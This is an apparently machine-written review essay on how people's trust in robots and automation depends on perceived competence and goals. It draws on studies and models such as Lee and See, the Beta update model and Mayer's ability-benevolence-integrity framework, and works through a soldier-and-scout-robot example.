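# How confidence in an agent's competence and goals shapes human trust

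## What it means to trust an autonomous agent

Trust in an autonomous agent is a person's expectation that a robot or software will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for several decades, at first in people who supervised autopilots and industrial controllers and more recently in people who work alongside robots. People cannot directly observe what an agent is trying to do or how well it can do it, so they infer both from what it does and reports. Researchers disagree about how far trust depends on those inferences.

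In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) simulate a mission in which a soldier and a scout robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building for gunmen and dangerous chemicals, then reports whether it thinks the building is safe. The soldier decides whether to wear protective gear, which takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. A soldier who enters a dangerous building without it dies, and the team has to search the whole town again. The soldier does not know how good the robot's sensors are, and in one version the camera sometimes misses gunmen. The soldier also does not know the robot's reward weights, the numbers that set how much an agent values each of several competing aims, here protecting the soldier's health and finishing the mission quickly. The experiment varied the robot's sensors and how it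 explained its reports, but not the weights. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that a designer who lowers the weight on health gets a robot that may let its teammate walk into buildings that might be dangerous in order to finish sooner.

Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, wrote the weights out for a similar search task. The reward for taking action a (enter with protection or without it), when D records whether a threat is present, is

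R(D, a) = −w_h · h(D, a) − w_c · c(a)

where h is the health lost, c is the time lost, and w_h and w_c are the weights on each. Suppose, for illustration, that an injury costs five times as much as the delay, and that the robot recommends whichever action has the smaller expected loss. A robot with a weight of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time will then recommend protection whenever it puts the chance of a threat above 5%. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7 it will do so only above about 47%. Now take a building where sound sensors would put the chance at 30%. A cautious robot with a bad camera might estimate 4% and advise going in unprotected. A hurried robot with good sensors estimates 30% and gives the same advice. The soldier hears the same sentence from both. A new camera would fix the first robot and do nothing for the second.

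### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most common definition in the field, which describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A soldier who can see through the window has no need to trust the robot, because they are not uncertain. Vulnerability is missing if the soldier would wear the gear whatever the robot reported, since they then have nothing at stake in the report and are not trusting the robot either.

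Other writers define trust differently. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most cited when Lee and See were writing, treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some authors treat it as the act of relying. In *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, a meta-analysis of trust questionnaires, Razin and Feigh (2023) found researchers calling trust an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a form of confidence and a form of reliance. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They place trust at the attitude step. This choice matters because, if trust were defined as behaviour, every influence on behaviour would count as trust, and an operator who trusts the automation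 but has no time to switch it on would be classed as distrusting it.

Reliance is the act of following the agent's advice or leaving it in charge. Delegation is handing the agent a task to carry out without step-by-step control. Laboratories use these terms differently. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, call it delegation when a pilot turns automation on unprompted and compliance when the pilot does so after a prompt. They measure reliance as the total time the automation runs.

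Acceptance is the willingness to adopt an agent and keep using it over time. People can withhold it for reasons that have little to do with whether the agent works. In *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, Sheridan (2019) gives the example of an espresso machine that makes good coffee but is returned to the shop because its owner finds it gaudy. Sheridan treats this as part of the subjective side of trust, but it seems clearer to call it a failure of acceptance, since the owner never doubted that the machine could make good coffee.

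Trustworthiness is a property of the agent, the degree to which it in fact deserves the person's expectation. Sheridan lists seven attributes that matter to trust and assigns five of them to the machine: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness when the task varies, understandability, and how well it signals what it will do next. The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user. Sheridan explains usefulness as the ability to do what is most important, for example in trading benefits against costs. This is close to what the reward weights determine in the search robot. So trustworthiness includes both competence and goal match, the degree to which the agent's goal is the one the person wants pursued.

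A person cannot directly observe a robot's capability or intention. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes the robot's true capability and intention from the observer's estimates of them, called inferred capability and inferred intention. These estimates can be wrong, especially early on, and one can be favorable while the other is not. Xie and colleagues give the example of a passenger who is confident that a self-driving car can handle a complex road but suspects that it will compromise safety to arrive sooner.

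People can also be more or less certain of an estimate, depending on how narrow a range of values they consider likely. Statisticians call this precision and define it as the inverse of the variance. Two soldiers may both think the robot is right 80% of the time, one after watching it in 5 buildings and the other after 500. The standard error is about 18 percentage points for the first soldier and under 2 for the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second soldier trusts the robot more or only knows better how much to trust it.

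### Calibration

A person's trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. Sheridan plotted trust against trustworthiness, so that a well-calibrated person moves along the diagonal, trusting the agent more as it becomes more trustworthy. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes the four corners of this plot, shown below for the search robot.

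| | The robot deserves trust | The robot does not deserve trust |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier trusts it | Justified trust: the soldier skips the gear in safe buildings and saves time | Overtrust (blind trust): the soldier enters unprotected on a bad report |
| The soldier does not trust it | Undertrust (missed opportunity): the soldier wears the gear everywhere and loses time | Justified distrust: the soldier disregards the report and takes precautions |

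Overtrust leads to misuse, which is relying on an agent when it doesn't merit reliance, and undertrust leads to disuse, which is rejecting help that would have been good. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Overtrust is an attitude, though, while misuse is an action. A soldier who thinks far too highly of the robot, but wears the gear because an officer ordered it, overtrusts the robot without misusing it.

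A person's trust can also be well calibrated on average but not in detail. Lee and See define resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the agent's ability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular parts of the system. In the 2016 experiment, the low-ability robot had a faulty camera while its other simulated sensors worked, so a soldier with specific trust would doubt its reports about gunmen but still believe those about chemicals.

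Lee and See label the trustworthiness axis in their version of the plot as the automation's capability. Taken literally, this means a robot with excellent sensors and no regard for the soldier's health would score high. Lee and See do consider goals, since they list an agent's purpose among the bases of trust, alongside its process and performance. But a researcher who scores trustworthiness by accuracy alone can easily record a soldier's justified wariness of such a robot as undertrust.

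The two axes also lack a common unit. There is no obvious way to decide whether a trust rating of 5 out of 7 is too high for a robot that is right 80% of the time. Many experimenters avoid this problem by comparing how often people follow the robot with how often it is right, but this measures reliance instead of trust.

### Measuring trust

Researchers can use rating scales to ask people directly about their trust. The oldest scales in this field come from Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray's work on operators of a simulated industrial process. Sheridan lists the six attributes they proposed: reliability, dependability, competence, predictability, faith and responsibility. Kristin Schaefer later developed a scale for robots, and Xie and colleagues asked their participants eight of its questions. The items are usually plain statements that respondents agree or disagree with. The HRI Scale Database's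 *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) reproduces one from Moritz Körber's questionnaire: "The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly." A scale can be as short as the single slider that Bhat and Shi had participants move after every building.

The better trust scales respond to how trustworthy a system is. According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people who use generative AI, McGrath and colleagues tested a widely used 12-item scale and a three-item version of it on current AI applications. Scores on both changed when the experimenters varied the system's trustworthiness, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But trust scales may not all measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared them statistically in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation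 trust constructs* and concluded that they were measuring two different constructs.

Behavioural measures record what people do instead of what they report. Experimenters count how often a participant follows a recommendation, takes over from the agent or hands it control. Xie and colleagues had participants choose between letting a simulated drone decide where to fly and giving up three points to steer it themselves. People have more reason to think carefully about a choice that can lose them points than about a rating on a slider.

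Trust ratings and measures of reliance often disagree. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had collected both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters raised the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence, their word for reliance. The correlation was somewhat higher in the search-robot task, at 0.43 between rated trust and compliance among the 140 people in the 2016 experiment. In the aviation study by Ranes and colleagues, neither the pilots' general inclination to trust technology nor their ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation, while the type of task and the workload did. With 17 pilots and trials of about five minutes, the study could easily have missed a real but modest link. Ratings can still be useful. In Muir's early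 experiments, more reliable automation received higher ratings and then more use, and trust and reliance can rise together within each person even when the correlation across people is low.

Ratings and compliance, both used to measure trust, disagreed most sharply in a later version of the search task. In *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), 61 students at a US military school each ran eight missions with a robot that was right about 80% of the buildings. In half the missions, the robot also stated how confident it was in each report. Those statements raised the students' rated trust in its ability from 2.99 to 5.07 out of 7 but lowered their compliance from 89.3% to 78.9%.

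The robot's stated confidence fell when its sensors conflicted, which tended to happen when it was wrong, so students could tell which reports to disregard. Their correct decisions rose from 69% to 85.1%. Because the robot flagged its doubtful reports, the students thought better of it but obeyed it less often. Wang and colleagues conclude from the 89.3% that the students over-trusted the robot in the missions without confidence statements. Yet the students rated it below the midpoint of the scale after those missions, so they had over-relied on a robot they did not much trust, perhaps because they had little else to go on.

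Other factors can also make the measures diverge. Lee and See mention workload, the effort of engaging the automation, and the operator's confidence in doing the job manually. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, describes students who said they had little trust in AI answers, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on them heavily, largely for social reasons. Behaviour is also ambiguous. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person whose choice matches the agent's advice may have followed it or reached the same conclusion alone. Even a compliance rate equal to the robot's accuracy proves little by itself, since a soldier could follow 80% of the reports from a robot that is 80% accurate and still accept incorrect reports and reject correct ones.

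### Four views of what trust consists of

Researchers who agree on these terms can still disagree about what produces the expectation. In the performance view, trust is a running record of the agent's successes and failures. A second view is that people judge competence and goals separately, so a good record alone is not enough for trust. Its usual starting point is Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's division of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Schoeller and colleagues set out the certainty view, in which trusting an agent means holding precise beliefs about how it will respond to one's own actions. A fourth view is that people often rely on agents without weighing competence or goals at all.

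These views make different predictions, which an experimenter can test. Suppose two robots have given equally good advice in the same hundred buildings, and the soldier then learns that one of them puts speed ahead of safety. If trust is a record of performance, the soldier should trust both robots as much as before. If people judge goals separately, trust in the robot that favors speed should fall. A robot that always sacrifices safety for speed is also very easy to predict, so the certainty view has to explain why a soldier would hesitate to trust it. And if soldiers follow both robots equally often whatever they believe about the sensors and the weights, something other than those beliefs must explain their reliance.

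## The view that trust follows observed performance

In the performance view, people base their trust in an agent on how well they have seen it perform. As a soldier watches the search robot report on a hundred buildings, correct reports raise the soldier's trust and wrong ones lower it. The robot's reward weights matter only if they change the results. This view is the oldest of the four and has the most data behind it. It is also easy to write as a formula, so researchers can check it against people's trust ratings one trial at a time.

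### Operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of the early evidence comes from people who ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) describe two experiments in which operators could leave a control task to the automation or do it by hand. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used the automation when they trusted it, took over when they distrusted it, and monitored it less the more they trusted it.

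Any sign of incompetence lowered the operators' trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A strict tally of results would leave out such a fault, but the operators seem to have treated it as evidence of what the automation might do later. The performance view is therefore more plausible if the record includes signs of competence as well as outcomes. Distrust also spread between functions of the same component but not to independent components, so the operators apparently judged each component separately.

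Muir and Moray's experiments may not hold up in every detail. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat them, from 2021, and classes it as failed because the new data did not show the original patterns. That is a good reason not to rest the performance view on these experiments alone.

For *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), Lee ran four more experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, under Moray's supervision. A fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Lee and Moray modelled this with an equation called ARMAV (autoregressive moving average vector), which calculates trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, how well the task went and whether a fault occurred.

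Operators' use of the automation depended on more than their trust in it. Lee also asked them how confident they were in controlling the plant by hand. A time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much they used the three automatic controllers. Some of this may be inertia, because the model was autoregressive and so predicted use partly from past use. Lee and Moray later summarized the result by saying that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when it doesn't.

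Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 65 out of 100. One rates their own manual skill at 50 and leaves the controller on, while the other rates theirs at 80 and switches the controller off. Differences in self-confidence can therefore explain some of the gap between trust ratings and reliance, so a supporter of the performance view can accept that gap and still hold that trust follows results.

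### What the meta-analyses found

The plant studies involved fixed automation, and robots might be different. For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) found 29 papers on trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental comparisons. They sorted the influences on trust into factors related to the robot, the human and the environment, and divided the robot factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, proximity and human likeness.

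Performance had the strongest relationship with trust on both measures. Its correlation with trust was 0.34, while no other factor reached 0.12. In the experiments, changing the robot's performance shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Human factors had almost no effect. The experimental figure for performance comes from only two studies, though their results were close (0.71 and 0.74).

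Hancock and colleagues also describe an armed robot called SWORD, which the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but malfunctions had caused it to move unexpectedly, and soldiers never used it in the field because they did not trust it to work safely.

*Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by Hancock and new co-authors, kept the three categories and added more influences to each. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of how older adults evaluate assistive robots, the update again found that the robot's performance and attributes affected trust more than the user's characteristics did. It also found that the user's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots had significant effects, which there had been too little data to show in 2011.

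*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) uses the update's effect sizes to check a simulation. The table lists them beside the 2011 results.

| Factor | Correlation, 2011 | Experimental effect (d), 2011 | Correlation, 2021, as given by Kalluri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Robot attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Human | 0.09 | −0.02 | 0.27 for ability, 0.22 for other characteristics |
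| Environment | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.27 for team, 0.17 for task |

The figures in the last column may be unreliable. Kalluri says the update covers 69 studies in one place and 142 in another, and gives two different confidence intervals for what seems to be the same team correlation. The 142 is the sum of the studies in each category, so it may count some of them more than once. If the correlation of 0.60 is roughly right, robot performance accounts for about 36% of the variation in trust, compared with about 12% in the 2011 estimate. That is a lot for a single factor in psychology, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

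In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) grouped studies from 2011 to mid-2020 by what the person stood to lose. In one group, people relied on a robot of unknown competence. In others, they disclosed personal information, played games for money or stood near a large, heavy robot. McKenna and colleagues conclude that studies in the first group, which concern robot performance, were the most likely to show gains in trust. This result was significant when they tested each group separately but not when they compared the groups with each other, so the data do not clearly show that performance matters more than the other risks.

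These reviews are also limited as a test of the four views because a review can rank only the factors that experimenters have studied. The search terms that Hancock and colleagues listed in 2011 include reliability-related ones such as "failure rate" and "false alarm", as well as personality, workload and culture, but none concerns the robot's goals or intentions. Hancock and colleagues wrote that people at the time saw robots as having no motives of their own, though the researchers expected this to change. We therefore can't infer from the high rank of performance how goals would have ranked.

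### Trust as a running count

Most of the studies in the 2011 review measured trust once, after the interaction, so they cannot show how it builds up. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, wrote a formula for the whole process. They represent a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α counts the evidence in the robot's favour and β the evidence against it. The update rule is

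after a success: α increases by w_s
after a failure: β increases by w_f
predicted trust = α / (α + β)

where w_s and w_f are the weights that the person gives to a success and a failure. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution.

For example, if a soldier starts with α = 3 and β = 2, trust is 3/5, or 0.60. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. If the robot then gets eight buildings right and two wrong, α rises to 11 and β to 6, so trust is now 11/17, or about 0.65. The soldier's trust has barely moved even though the robot was right 80% of the time, because the two failures added half as much to β as the eight successes added to α.

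Guo and Yang chose this formula because it reproduces three regularities that earlier experimenters had reported. One is that a person's current trust depends on their earlier trust. A more suspicious soldier who starts with α = 1 and β = 4 (trust of 0.20) and sees the same record over the ten buildings ends with trust of 9/17, or about 0.53. The gap between the two soldiers' trust shrinks from 0.40 to 0.12.

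Failures also tend to affect trust more than successes. The first soldier's trust rises from 0.60 to 0.67 if the robot gets its first building right, but falls to 0.43 if it gets that building wrong. The unequal weights are only part of the reason, because someone who already trusts a robot has little room to trust it more. For a soldier with α = 9 and β = 1 who gives successes and failures the same weight of 1, a success raises trust from 0.90 to 0.91, while a failure lowers it to 0.82. A sharp drop after a failure therefore doesn't prove that a person weighs failures more heavily. For a very distrustful person, the formula predicts that a success will have the larger effect.

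The remaining regularity is that trust stabilises with experience. As α and β grow, each new event changes the ratio less. If the robot keeps up its 80% record for a hundred buildings, the first soldier's trust reaches 0.66, and one more failure lowers it by about 0.01, compared with 0.17 at the start. In the long run, trust approaches

r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

where r is the robot's reliability. For this soldier the limit is 0.67. With equal weights it would be 0.80, the robot's actual success rate. If we read trust as an estimate of reliability, then a person who counts failures double will undertrust the robot however long they work with it. More experience makes them surer of a figure that is too low.

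Guo and Yang tested the formula on data from 39 people, who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats. An automatic detector helped them and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The participants rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the starting values and weights from the other 38 people's data and that person's first ten ratings. They then predicted that person's remaining ratings, updating the estimates with a new rating every ten trials.

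On a scale from 0 to 1, Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. OPTIMo, a model by Xu and Dudek, treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from both the robot's performance and what the person does, such as taking over control. Guo and Yang removed the behavioural part of OPTIMo so that all three models used the same information. This makes the comparison of the formulas fair, but it doesn't test OPTIMo as it was designed. They also didn't compare their model with a simple rule that repeats the person's last rating, which might have done quite well because most people's ratings settled down after the early trials.

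Models like these already have engineering uses. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (Wang, Humphrey and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which a planner estimates the operator's trust in each robot, using a model that builds on OPTIMo. The planner then assigns more destinations to the robots the operator trusts more.

### People who respond differently to the same record

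The Beta formula did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang divided their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the three regularities; "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated widely; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout. Four people almost always reported very low trust in a detector that was right at least 70% of the time. The formula can account for their reports if β starts very large, but then their initial attitude explains their trust and the detector's record hardly matters.

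Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, looked more closely at how people differ. They had 51 people supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. The supervisors chose how far the swarm should spread out. A wider formation covers ground faster but detects survivors less reliably. As they worked, the supervisors reported any change in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points.

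Williams and colleagues fitted what engineers call a switched linear model. In the middle of the trust scale, it has the form

T(next) = A·T(now) + B·P(now) + G

where T is trust, P is the swarm's performance and G is a constant. A states how much of the present trust carries over, and B how strongly performance affects it. The switch is that A, B and G take one set of values when P is negative and another when it is not, so the model lets people lose trust at a different rate from the one at which they gain it.

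They then grouped people by their values of A. About 59% were what they call ambivalent, meaning their trust carried over at nearly the same rate whether the swarm was doing well or badly. Another 33% were pessimistic, quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. The remaining 8%, about four people, were optimistic and showed the reverse. So the rule that trust is easier to lose than to gain describes many people but not all. The ambivalent group was still not fully symmetric, because its B was 24.2 for poor performance and 8.9 for good performance.

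In the pessimistic group, both values of B are negative, so within either mode better performance lowers predicted trust, contrary to the performance view. This may only be noise in a small group, but it suggests that the swarm's moment-to-moment performance predicted trust poorly for about a third of the participants. The supervisors' own choices also affected how many survivors the swarm found, so some of them may have blamed or credited themselves for the results.

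### Does the order of events matter?

The Beta formula counts successes and failures but ignores their order. Suppose one soldier's robot gets its first two buildings wrong and the next eight right, while another's gets eight right and then two wrong. If both soldiers start at 0.60 with the weights used above, both end at 11/17. But the second soldier has just watched two failures in a row, so it would be odd if both trusted their robots equally. Experimenters have reported recency effects, in which late events count for more than early ones.

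Models that carry over only part of the previous trust, as ARMAV does, give more weight to recent results. Suppose that after each building the new trust is 80% of the old trust plus 20% of the latest result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The soldier who saw the failures first ends at 0.90, and the one who saw them last ends at 0.60. Williams and colleagues also emphasize recent events, defining performance as the swarm's recent rate of finding survivors minus a long-run rate, which represents what the supervisor has come to expect. On this measure, a poor swarm that improves can gain trust while a good one that gets worse loses it. They built this assumption into the model, though, so the model's success is only weak evidence for it.

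Ignoring the order of results is reasonable only if the robot's ability is constant, which Guo and Yang state as a limitation of their model. In that case, early and late failures are equally good evidence of its ability. If a robot's camera can break or the robot can learn, recent results are better evidence of its present ability, and a sensible observer will give them more weight. The detector in the drone experiment did not change, and the session took about an hour, so the data could not show how well the formula works for a robot whose ability changes.

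Shrinking α and β a little before each update adds forgetting to the formula, but this conflicts with the claim that trust stabilises. If the soldier's totals shrink by 10% each time and every event adds 1, their sum levels off at about 10, and each new result then carries about a tenth of the total weight. A failure in the thousandth building will lower trust about as much as one in the fiftieth would have from the same level of trust. Supporters of the performance view therefore have to decide how much people forget, which may depend on whether those people think the robot can change. This is compatible with the basic idea that trust follows results, but it means that a person's beliefs about the robot affect how they interpret its record.

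### Whose goals define a success?

All of these models treat each event as a success or a failure, or at least as better or worse, so someone has to decide which it is. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), people supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object itself or ask the supervisor to do it by remote control. The paper's trust model treats a request for help as a reliable experience when obstacles block the way to the object and as a faulty one when the way is clear. It also treats the experience as faulty if the supervisor steps in before the robot has tried, even though the robot might have succeeded.

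These labels are sensible, but they depend on what the designers wanted. Under the team's scoring, a successful attempt earns 3 points, a failed one loses 4, and a request for help earns 1. If the supervisor does not interfere, a robot that succeeds with probability p can expect 3p − 4(1 − p) points from trying, which beats asking for help when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Another supervisor might think a failure, which can mean a collision, should lose 10 points. For this person, the robot should try only when p is above 11/13, or about 85%. If a robot with an 80% chance of success goes ahead, a supervisor who agrees with the team's scoring will see a good decision and this one will see a reckless one, even if they agree completely about how capable the robot is.

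Soldiers searching for gunmen may judge the same advice differently. If the robot recommends protective gear and the building turns out to be empty, a soldier in a hurry may mind the lost minute, while a cautious one may think the advice was right given the risk. Bhat and Shi score the robot's success by the human's own reward. Guo and Yang's formula gives all failures the same weight, so it treats a missed threat and a false alarm alike, although few people would.

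A performance-based model of trust can include the match between a person's goals and a robot's, even if no one mentions goals. A robot with the wrong priorities will produce more outcomes that the person dislikes. If the person counts these as failures, trust will fall, and the data will look like a simple response to poor performance.

A supporter of the performance view can accept this and say that people judge results by their own standards. That seems right, but it means that goals matter to trust at least through how people score results. The view still predicts that a soldier who learns that a robot prefers speed to safety will not change their trust in it while its record stays the same. The drone and swarm experiments cannot test this prediction because they never changed what participants believed about the agent's goals while holding its results fixed.

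## The view that people judge competence and goals separately

In the two-belief view, a person who works with an agent judges both how well it can do the task and what it is trying to do. High confidence in one does not make up for low confidence in the other. Unlike the performance view, this view predicts that a soldier who learns of the search robot's preference for speed will trust the robot less, regardless of its record. The view comes from research on how people trust each other at work, and psychologists and computer scientists have since applied it to machines.

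### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) listed 23 earlier accounts of why one person trusts another. Some named a single characteristic of the trusted person, and one named ten. Mayer and colleagues thought three characteristics could explain most of that trust.

Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular domain, so a company may trust an employee to do technical analysis but not to make first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the person seems to want to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the person follows principles the truster finds acceptable. Someone who seeks profit at all costs follows a principle, but lacks integrity according to anyone who rejects that principle.

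Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee looking for a mentor to show that a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity can undermine trust. If the employee admits a mistake to a mentor who is knowledgeable and honest but feels no attachment to them, the mentor might use the information in a way that helps the company but hurts the employee. A kind mentor who doesn't know what to share with whom could also damage the employee's career.

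Mayer and colleagues call ability, benevolence and integrity "separable", meaning that each can vary without the others, even if they are often related. They leave open how low one can fall before trust fails. For example, an employee whose manager favours them at the expense of others has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but may wonder when the manager will betray them too. Mayer and colleagues also expect the balance between the three to shift over time. People can learn about someone's integrity from third parties before dealing with them, but need direct experience to judge their benevolence.

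Mayer and Davis tested the model in a 14-month field study, *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (1999). Employees' trust in top management rose after their company introduced an appraisal system they found more acceptable. Their judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity statistically accounted for the link between their opinion of the system and their trust in management. This fits the model, but it is weaker evidence that people weigh the three separately, because employees who come to like their managers may rate them higher on everything.

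### From managers to machines

Two of the three characteristics, benevolence and integrity, concern the trusted party's goals. In the search robot, benevolence would roughly correspond to the weight it gives the soldier's health. Integrity would correspond to following rules that the soldier accepts, such as reporting a possible threat even when this slows the mission. Both are part of goal match, so for a machine the three characteristics reduce to two beliefs, one about competence and one about goals.

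In *Trust and the Discrepancy between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues use a similar list for robots, treating trust as an expectation that a robot will be reliable, competent, sincere or ethical. Reliability and competence concern how well the robot performs, while sincerity and ethics concern what it is trying to do. The researchers also point out that people judge competence partly by inferring abilities they have never observed. A robot that can tutor a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy, but people find it hard to imagine a being with such isolated skills.

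There is less evidence that people judge a machine's goals the way they judge a manager's. *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust* (Atkinson and Clark, 2013) reports informal interviews with people who knew autonomous or robotic systems. A doctor and a surgical technician said they would look for predictability and competence in an autonomous surgical robot. Astronauts named safety and predictability as the keys to trusting Robonaut, NASA's robotic assistant. According to its developers, however, the astronauts stopped distrusting it when it wore a spacesuit like theirs, even though the suit was no evidence of its skill and very little evidence of its goals.

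The project's final report, *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015), describes a survey in which people decided whether to rely on an autonomous agent in several imagined situations. Atkinson concluded that competence, predictability, openness and safety all matter when people judge such systems. But the survey was built around those four qualities and left out benevolence, so it can't show whether people weigh a machine's goals. People's general statements about which qualities mattered most to them also poorly predicted what they then chose to delegate, which is a reason to be careful with self-reports.

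### Why a single probability is not enough

Guo and Yang's formula sums up a person's trust in one number, the share of the evidence that favours the robot. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue that any such number leaves out too much. They were answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who thought the word "trust" added nothing to the calculation of risk in commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but they think people need to know what the probability is based on. For example, an anxious father who hears that a boy is accompanying his daughter home asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, rather than the probability of an assault.

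In their theory, trust includes a competence belief, that the agent is able to do the task, and a disposition belief, that it will actually do it. Other researchers call these competence trust and disposition trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone combine them as

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

where each factor is how sure the person is that the circumstances allow the action, that the agent can do it and that the agent will do it. They assume that the factors are independent.

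Suppose the circumstances are fine, so opportunity is 1. A soldier who is 90% sure of a robot's ability and 50% sure of its willingness has a degree of trust of 0.45. The result is the same for a second robot if the soldier is 50% sure of its ability and 90% sure of its willingness. Yet the soldier should ask for new priorities for the first robot and a new camera for the second. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a person might rely on one robot and refuse the other, even though the degree of trust is equal.

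Williamson could reply that 0.45 is still a probability, and is all the soldier needs to decide whether to follow the robot today. Breaking it down into competence and goals would then matter only for repairs. This reply works if both kinds of failure are equally bad, because the soldier has no reason to care which one occurs.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, turned the theory into a formal logic, so that a computer could check statements about trust. They define trust as a belief-weighted expectation. In simplified form,

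trust = Σ b(h) · v(h)

where h is a possible history of events, including what the partner has privately decided to aim for, b(h) is how likely the truster thinks that history is, and v(h) is the partner's chance of completing the task if it is the true one. Competence trust and disposition trust differ only in v. For competence trust, v is the partner's best chance under any intention open to them. For disposition trust, it is their worst chance under the intentions they might really adopt.

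Their running example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn their combined 15 dollars into 40. He then either shares equally, leaving each with 20, or keeps everything. Suppose Alice has invested and thinks Bob is equally likely to be an investor, who will share, or an opportunist, who will keep everything.

| What Bob might be | Alice's belief | Could he share? | Will he share? |
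|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Alice's trust** | | **1 (competence)** | **1/2 (disposition)** |

Alice is certain that Bob can share but only half sure that he will. More evidence of his skill as an investor would not resolve her doubt.

The logic derives the consequences of Alice's beliefs but does not explain where those beliefs come from. The value of 1/2 follows from the assumption that she finds both types equally likely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of disposition trust uses Bob's real range of intentions, which Alice usually cannot observe, and they sketch an alternative that uses her expectations. Their theory describes how an agent could reason about trust, so we need separate evidence before treating it as a description of how people do.

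### When greater competence makes matters worse

If Alice invests her 10 dollars, she has a 50% chance of getting 20, so her expected return is the same 10 dollars she would have by keeping her money. If Bob could make her lose more than her stake, the same 50% chance would be a good reason to refuse. So the size of the possible loss matters, and it can differ between an agent that fails and an agent that succeeds at the wrong thing.

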